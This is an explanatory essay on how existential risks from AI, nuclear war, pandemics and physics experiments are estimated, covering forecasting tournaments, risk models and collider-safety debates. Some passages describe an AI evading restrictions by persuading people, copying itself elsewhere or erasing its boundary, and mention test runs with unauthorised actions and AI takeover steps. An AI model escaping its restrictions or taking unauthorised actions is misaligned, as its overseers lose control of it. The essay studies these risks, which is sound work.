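Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would have to contain to evaluate the hypothesis that almost any goal people might give an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They call this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

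Their method is to take an argument for the hypothesis and ask what a model must include to test it. If someone argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the dispute, however precise it is. The argument about AI says that people will describe their goals imperfectly, that an AI pursuing those goals will disrupt the world for resources, that people cannot survive enough disruption, and that a powerful AI will get round any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive five conditions:

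1. Someone must have designed or chosen the model mainly to represent the real problem with reasonable accuracy.
2. Things people care about, such as happiness and harm, cannot be basic parts of the model. A model in which the AI simply chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of defining them.
3. The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in the modelled world.
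4. Some outcomes must represent human extinction. Many environments that researchers use to study AI have none.
5. The AI must have at least one realistic way round its restrictions.

They illustrate the last condition with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, copy its program to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or use a trick its designers had not thought of. A model needs to include at least one of these possibilities.

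To prove anything rigorously, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategies and show that they were the best. They can do this for simple games, including some forms of poker. But each of the five conditions seems to make a model more complicated and so harder to solve. The real world meets all five and is far too complicated to solve.

Researchers could experiment instead, but nobody should directly test whether AI causes extinction. Even indirect tests may require building more powerful AI, which would increase any danger. Kovarik and colleagues therefore fear that present scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI threatens extinction.

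This is a suspicion that a good model would be hard to build, not a proof that none can exist. The conditions come from one argument about an AI with unlimited ability to pursue its goal, and Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether such an AI is possible. They also suggest that researchers might split the problem into smaller questions to answer separately. If the danger is hard to study, a lack of scientific evidence counts less against it, but the difficulty is not evidence for it, since many imaginary dangers would also be hard to study.

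### Engineering models and the data they can use

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which they developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, to split a large risk into smaller questions. They use fault trees and similar tools to estimate how likely an accident is. Nuclear engineers can base these estimates on how often pumps and valves have failed. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI. Assessors using their version trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, then judge the likelihood and severity of each path against common scales.

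Cybercrime suits this approach because it already has a record. In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. A simplified version of the calculation is:

yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated the harm without AI. It then asked experts how AI with a given score on hacking tests would change each quantity, and used repeated random draws to reflect the experts' uncertainty in the result. For example, with invented numbers, if AI led to 20% more attackers and 50% more attacks from each, and raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, yearly harm would be 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.7 times as high. Predicting real crime from a test score still depends on judgement, and some of the judgements came from language models rather than human experts.

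A modeller calculating the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic could use Hong and colleagues' estimate that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate applies only to AI models from mid-2025. No one has comparably measured the chance that someone with the skill would release a pathogen.

Models of AI takeover can now use data for their early steps. AISI's hacking tests measure some of the abilities in Carlsmith's first step, and Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 model estimates how much AI speeds up its own development. For the third and fourth steps, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, though the conditions were unusual and no harm resulted. A modeller would have to use judgement to estimate from this the chance of AI causing more than $1 trillion of damage. For the fifth step,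 the only evidence is cases like those of July 2026, in which people regained control after far smaller failures. The sixth step, that a future run by AI would be bad, depends partly on values, which tests and incident records can't settle.

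## What experts and forecasters estimate for each danger

Carlsmith reached his 5% by judging six steps separately. Most published estimates of AI risk instead come from asking informed people how likely the whole catastrophe is. The same people can answer the same question about nuclear war or a pandemic, which allows a direct numerical comparison between AI and the older dangers.

The two best-known sets of estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament brought together experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions). The table shows each group's median, which is the middle estimate when all are put in order.

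| Danger | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord | Extinction by 2100, experts | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | – | 0.0043% (all natural dangers except disease) | 0.05% (all natural dangers except disease) |
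| All dangers | 16.7% | 6% | 1% | 9% |

The columns measure different outcomes. Ord's estimates include permanent collapse as well as extinction. The tournament defined extinction as the world population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Ten percent of humanity is over 800 million people today, about 80 times the usual threshold, and neither world war would have counted as a catastrophe.

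Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe involving mass death, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and tastylive's *Fight Club* gives the nuclear experts' median for nuclear war as 8%.

The ranking also depends on who makes the estimates. Ord rated engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters rated nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Ord and the superforecasters put AI, nuclear war and natural dangers in the same order. Rose Hadshar and the institute write that they agree on the ratios between these dangers, but Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, and the superforecasters' is only about five times theirs.

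### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, argued, and revised their forecasts. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for these questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well if those predictions were close. The organisers hoped that the best way to predict other people's careful estimates would be to think carefully about the question.

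The fifth of participants who did this best gave lower estimates. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower numbers, because the group included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

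The experts were an unusual sample too. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

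The pandemic estimates have an even narrower basis. The organisers worried that written arguments about extinction by disease might help someone cause it, so they asked those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Williams, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that seven specialists in biological risk answered the final survey, so the experts' 1% for engineered pandemics is the median of seven answers.

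### Why the disagreement persisted

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the published chart.

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the organisers say. In proportion, the gaps on extinction were similar, with experts rating it about eight times as likely as superforecasters did for AI and about seven times as likely for nuclear war. For nuclear catastrophe, the experts' estimate was only double. People who gave high numbers for one danger also tended to give high numbers for the others, which suggests that part of the gap comes from a general outlook rather than views about AI in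 particular.

Doubts about whether powerful AI is coming soon explain only some of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. The remaining disagreement is about whether such AI would kill nearly everyone, and many of the sceptical arguments were about logistics. One team thought that an AI fighting its human rivals would have little reason to hunt down remote tribes.

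Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament. They suggest that people looked for evidence for what they already thought, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

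Some participants blamed the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, by which time the original reasoning was hard to recall. Another would have preferred to discuss the assumptions on calls. But there was also a very wide gap at the start of a smaller follow-up project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They were asked to find the questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

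When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, experts and superforecasters in the original tournament still gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. Someone who thinks AI is the smaller danger may favor it for extra resources if they also think it gets too little attention.

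### How the wording changes the answer

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers first listed events with known odds, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction from AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. titotal, who quotes these results from the organisers' paper, attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen.

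Anchoring could push answers up or down. People rarely use percentages for very unlikely events, so asking for a percentage may push answers above 1%, while a list of extremely rare events may push them far below it. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which change mattered more. Either way, most of these people cannot have had a firm belief about extinction before the survey.

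Nobody repeated the experiment with the tournament's participants. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on them, because experts had mostly thought about the question before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If new wording cut the AI experts' estimate only a hundredfold, their 3% would become 0.03%.

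AI researchers' survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Those asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, gave a median of 5%. Others, asked for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, so the medians leave out the views of most of them.

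Low estimates can be careless too, but titotal describes how people inflate estimates to avoid sounding overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

### The forecasts checked so far

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, but none of those questions was about a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened.

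Both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

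The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. They did much better than the public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. That forecast had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so nobody can use this record to choose between the experts' 3% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters' mistakes count against their view of how fast AI would improve, but even when they assumed very powerful AI would arrive, they gave extinction only a 1% chance.

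### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasts of AI extinction are based on neither past cases nor a reliable model, and their objection applies to all of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reject the reference classes that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. They write that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

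They also read the reasons the tournament's participants gave. Few participants used quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built powerful AI. Most of the reasoning was speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

Their standard applies to governments, which they think should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that nobody can justify to the public. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as help with private decisions. They also accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set that aside because the people proposing restrictions rely on high estimates.

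Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why a good track record does not make up for a missing explanation in forecasts of AI extinction, even though many people trust weather forecasters without understanding their models. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to so different a subject, the outcome is too far in the future to check, and scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor quantify the third reason.

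### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. How many forecasts would each have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score?

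They consider two scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They estimate that the test would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, and conclude that exaggeration of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

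But F and G forecast different events in that analysis, so most of the noise comes from chance differences between the two sets of questions. A tournament can give both forecasters the same questions. They then get the same score on every question with a true probability of 1% or more, so only the 1% of questions with lower probabilities can separate them.

Call G's minimum forecast ε, which is 0.01 here, and let p be an event's true probability. Under the logarithmic score, F gains about ε − p on G each time an event with p below ε fails to happen, and loses ln(ε/p) each time one does happen. Averaging over all questions, and doing the same for the Brier score, gives these results:

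| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the advantage | about ε²/4 = 0.000025 | about ε⁴/3 ≈ 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed: 2.71 × variance ÷ advantage² | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

The 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations corresponding to a 95% chance on a bell curve. The true distribution is somewhat lopsided, because F loses a lot when a rare event happens. Allowing for that raises the two estimates of how many questions are needed to roughly 140,000 and 100,000. The test therefore takes about 100,000 shared questions under either score, a thousand times fewer than a hundred million and ten million times fewer than a trillion.

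Only 1 in 100 of those questions has a true probability below 1%, so an organiser who could select events that unlikely in advance would need only about 800 to 1,400 questions. That is still several times as many as the whole tournament had, but a forecasting website could collect them over some years.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor's opening example is a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 1 in a million. Suppose this forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.99^300). The same test takes about 30,000 events for someone who says 1 in 10,000, so exaggeration does become very hard to detect at the lowest probabilities.

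The corrected calculation no longer supports the claim that nobody could ever detect the bias, but the other two barriers remain. Even if a forecaster proved accurate about a thousand rare storms, bank failures and coups, people would still have to decide whether that skill applied to AI. Also, nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of the right number has reason to choose from the high end of the range. They specify in a footnote that the forecaster should report the average of the range instead of its midpoint. But as critics of Bates's calculation pointed out, the average is the correct probability for someone who does not know which value is true, so reporting it is hardly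 a bias.

Their point about selection is stronger. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought superforecasters deserved more trust than AI experts, because specialists in other fields have often forecast worse than trained generalists. The 2025 results do not support this preference, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

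### Replies

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament before moving to the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that everyone who discusses the future already makes forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the risk possibly negligible and say that restricting AI would probably increase it. She argued that a number would at least make clear how large an increase they expect, and that changes in an estimate are informative even when people dispute its level. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on 24 February.

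The example shows that forecasters can do well on an event that seems unique, but they had three advantages that forecasters of an AI catastrophe lack. There had been many earlier invasions, satellites had photographed the troops, and the answer came within three months.

Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power across the United States for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The mistake helps her case in one way, since nobody could have found it if she had written that the sceptic would become "much more worried", but consistent numbers can also be wrong.

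Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised two further problems. First, if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or harmful either. Second, an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth can be defined by assuming that people do nothing, but AI risk can't, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. An estimate of AI risk therefore includes a guess about how well people will respond, and two forecasters who agree about the technology can give different estimates because they disagree about what governments will do.

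### Which objections also apply to the older dangers

That last problem applies equally to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which also depend on what people do. Tournament participants gave overall estimates, so they had to guess which safeguards governments would adopt.

Forecasters also struggled to decide which past events to base their estimates on for the older dangers. For natural pandemics, the tournament's teams disagreed about which centuries to count. They mostly calculated that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity about once every 300 years, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100, then lowered that estimate because medicine has improved. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to count failed attempts. Most counted only successful attacks on the scale in question, and usually found none. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert whom Hickman quotes, compares forecasting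 the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern American election from results before 1804.

Estimates for engineered pandemics are also inconsistent. Williams reports that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and attacks by states or terrorists. Yet the experts' combined estimate of extinction from engineered and natural diseases was 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Either one group did not base its total on its answers about these routes, or the experts had in mind routes that the questions left out.

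Nuclear specialists and forecasters also disagree about outcomes short of extinction. In the institute's 2024 study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert gave a 4.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Spread evenly over the period, those are about 0.2% and 0.05% a year. Either rate is compatible with the 80 years without a nuclear war.

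In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods used to put numbers on existential hazards of every kind, from individual opinions to surveys, fault trees and large simulations. They judged each method on its rigour, how well it handled uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and how useful it was for policy. They found no single best method. Their main complaint was that people who study existential risk often repeated numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. That criticism therefore applies to much of the research on existential risk, and AI differs mainly in having less evidence for making better estimates.

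Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasts of nearer, more clearly defined events, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since tried this for AI and disease. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then again assuming that AI models had passed particular tests. The experts' estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*. It fell almost to 0.3% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

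These numbers are judgements, and there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics to compare them with. But part of the forecast could be checked quickly. Most participants had expected AI models not to reach the assumed level of ability until at least 2030, but tests the institute ran with the research group SecureBio suggested that the models already had some of that ability.

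## How dangers without precedent have been judged

Nobody would be left to record a human extinction, so anyone who accepts only past cases as evidence has to dismiss every extinction risk, even an asteroid that astronomers can see coming. Physicists have twice had to judge whether something people were about to do for the first time could destroy the world. They had no past cases, so they relied on theory, pessimistic assumptions and similar events in nature.

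### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of this was very low. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, two leaders of the bomb project, decided that experiments were needed to confirm his estimate. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

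A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as X-rays, which mostly escape because air is transparent to them. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version they ignored the electrical repulsion that usually keeps nitrogen nuclei apart. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was still about 1.6, at a temperature far beyond anything the bombs of the time could produce.

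The safety factor was only 1.6, but the real margin was probably larger because the assumptions were pessimistic. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's team had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and it did not ignite the air.

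Konopinski's team mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but did not put a number on the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) describes asking Bethe about this figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Although the physics was sound, nobody had derived the probability from it.

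### Collider safety and the asteroid test

In 1999 some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also argued that similar collisions happen naturally when cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Moon or each other. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago, and astronomers should see more exploding stars.

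Two teams, one including Wit Busza and the other Arnon Dar, used these observations to calculate upper limits on the risk from running the collider for ten years. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied such limits by the world population of 6 billion to find the expected number of deaths. The table applies his method to all five limits.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
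|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, fast destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero. But Dar's team called its limits "safe and stringent", and Busza's team wrote in its first draft that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so a limit equivalent to 120 deaths could not be reassuring by itself. Busza's team withdrew its comments and relied on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not dispute.

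He also showed that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The limits correspond to a strangelet production rate at which the Moon would, on average, have suffered one fatal collision by now. Even at that rate, it would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Dar's team made a similar mistake in saying that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time, which is 50 million ten-year runs, a risk of 1 in 50 million per run would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

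Some people involved in the decision at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed another standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. An artificial risk is acceptable under this test if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid impact. A stricter version requires it to be much smaller. A 10 km asteroid hits Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, the yearly risk of extinction from such an impact might be about one in a billion. Over ten years that is 1 in 100 million, so only the least cautious limit in the table passes.

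Kent accepted that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable, but he raised two objections. First, an unavoidable natural risk does not justify imposing an avoidable one. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. Second, asteroid impacts may be avoidable. NASA's deflection of Dimorphos has since strengthened this point.

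Kent himself drew on British rules for nuclear waste, which required the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group of people to stay below one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gave a limit of about 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) a year, far stricter than the asteroid test. Counting future generations would make it stricter still. He admitted that a rule like this ignores the benefits of research and might be impossible to apply consistently. He mainly wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

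### When the argument itself may be wrong

Safety calculations usually give the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the chance that it is wrong:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

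Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

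A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study estimated that 1 to 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in the calculation by Dar's team. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

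Highly skilled physicists can get a calculation badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. They had neglected reactions involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, and those reactions contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

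Ord and colleagues call this a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory but left out something important when they applied it. The ignition calculation came from the same laboratory, but it was less exposed to this kind of mistake because its creators had tried to overstate the danger, while the Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual result.

Very small probability estimates deserve particular suspicion. In a talk about black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The LHC may have been extremely safe, but the evidence could not justify that number, because no physicist can be that sure of having made no mistake.

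A second, independent argument helps because both would have to fail. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons why the LHC would not create a dangerous black hole:

- Several physical theories predict that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth.
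- If it was both stable and uncharged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or would grow quickly inside dense stars too. Astronomers can see that those stars have survived.

The formula's weakness is that it needs a value for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, but does not supply one. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and its conclusion may still be true. If the reader had put that chance at one in a billion, the total would have stayed at one in a billion. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues replied that physicists would have to justify such a low value. They accepted that someone could raise the same doubt about dropping a pencil, but in that case not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

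The formula also limits how confidently anyone can predict catastrophe. Suppose someone has an argument that AI will certainly cause human extinction, and would put the chance at 10% if the argument were unsound. To be 99% confident of extinction, that person would have to be about 98.9% sure that the argument was sound. It is hard to be that sure of a long argument about technology that nobody has built.

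A confident sceptic has the same problem. A sceptic might put the risk from AI at 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sceptic's reasoning is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can raise or lower a mid-range estimate. Suppose there were an even chance that Carlsmith's argument, with its original estimate of 5%, was flawed. If the risk given a flawed argument were 1%, the overall estimate would fall to 3%. If it were 20%, the overall estimate would rise to 12.5%.

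### What survival so far can show

The long survival of humans limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be, including the risk from dangers nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed that this risk had been the same every year. If the yearly rate is μ (mu), the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt).

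*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider any higher risk almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so they rule out risks above that level with only modest confidence. If they instead count the roughly 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the one-in-ten limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century.

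These limits agree with other evidence, such as how long other human species lasted and how rarely mass extinctions have happened. But they apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. By the same one-in-ten standard, 80 years of nuclear weapons without human extinction rule out only extinction risks above 2.8% a year. Four years of a new technology rule out only risks above 44% a year. Humanity's survival of its earlier inventions is therefore very weak evidence that it will survive AI.

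Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. They note that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their highest limit on natural risk. But Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption.

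### Whether survivors' records understate danger

The past might look safer than it was because only survivors can record it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that wipe out all observers occur, because nobody can find one in their own past. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had identified this problem in 2005, in the debate over collider safety. If collisions sometimes destroyed planets, people on the surviving planets would still see a clean record. Nobody before them had noticed this gap in the safety case for the RHIC collider, which had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the problem and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

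Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that such records are biased. Much of the wider debate depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that in the dangerous world there was a 90% chance that a catastrophe would have prevented anyone from being here today. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the chance that the world is dangerous falls from 50% to about 9%, because survival was ten times as likely in the safe world. If people must take their existence for granted, they learn nothing from survival and the chance stays at 50%.

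Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the bias could matter if it exists. They modelled how long early humans might have taken to become able to study their own past. If extinction had been very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to gain this ability would usually have gained it unusually quickly, and so would have a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against such a high risk, even allowing for the bias. In the simplest model, the bias less than doubled the upper limits on natural extinction risk.

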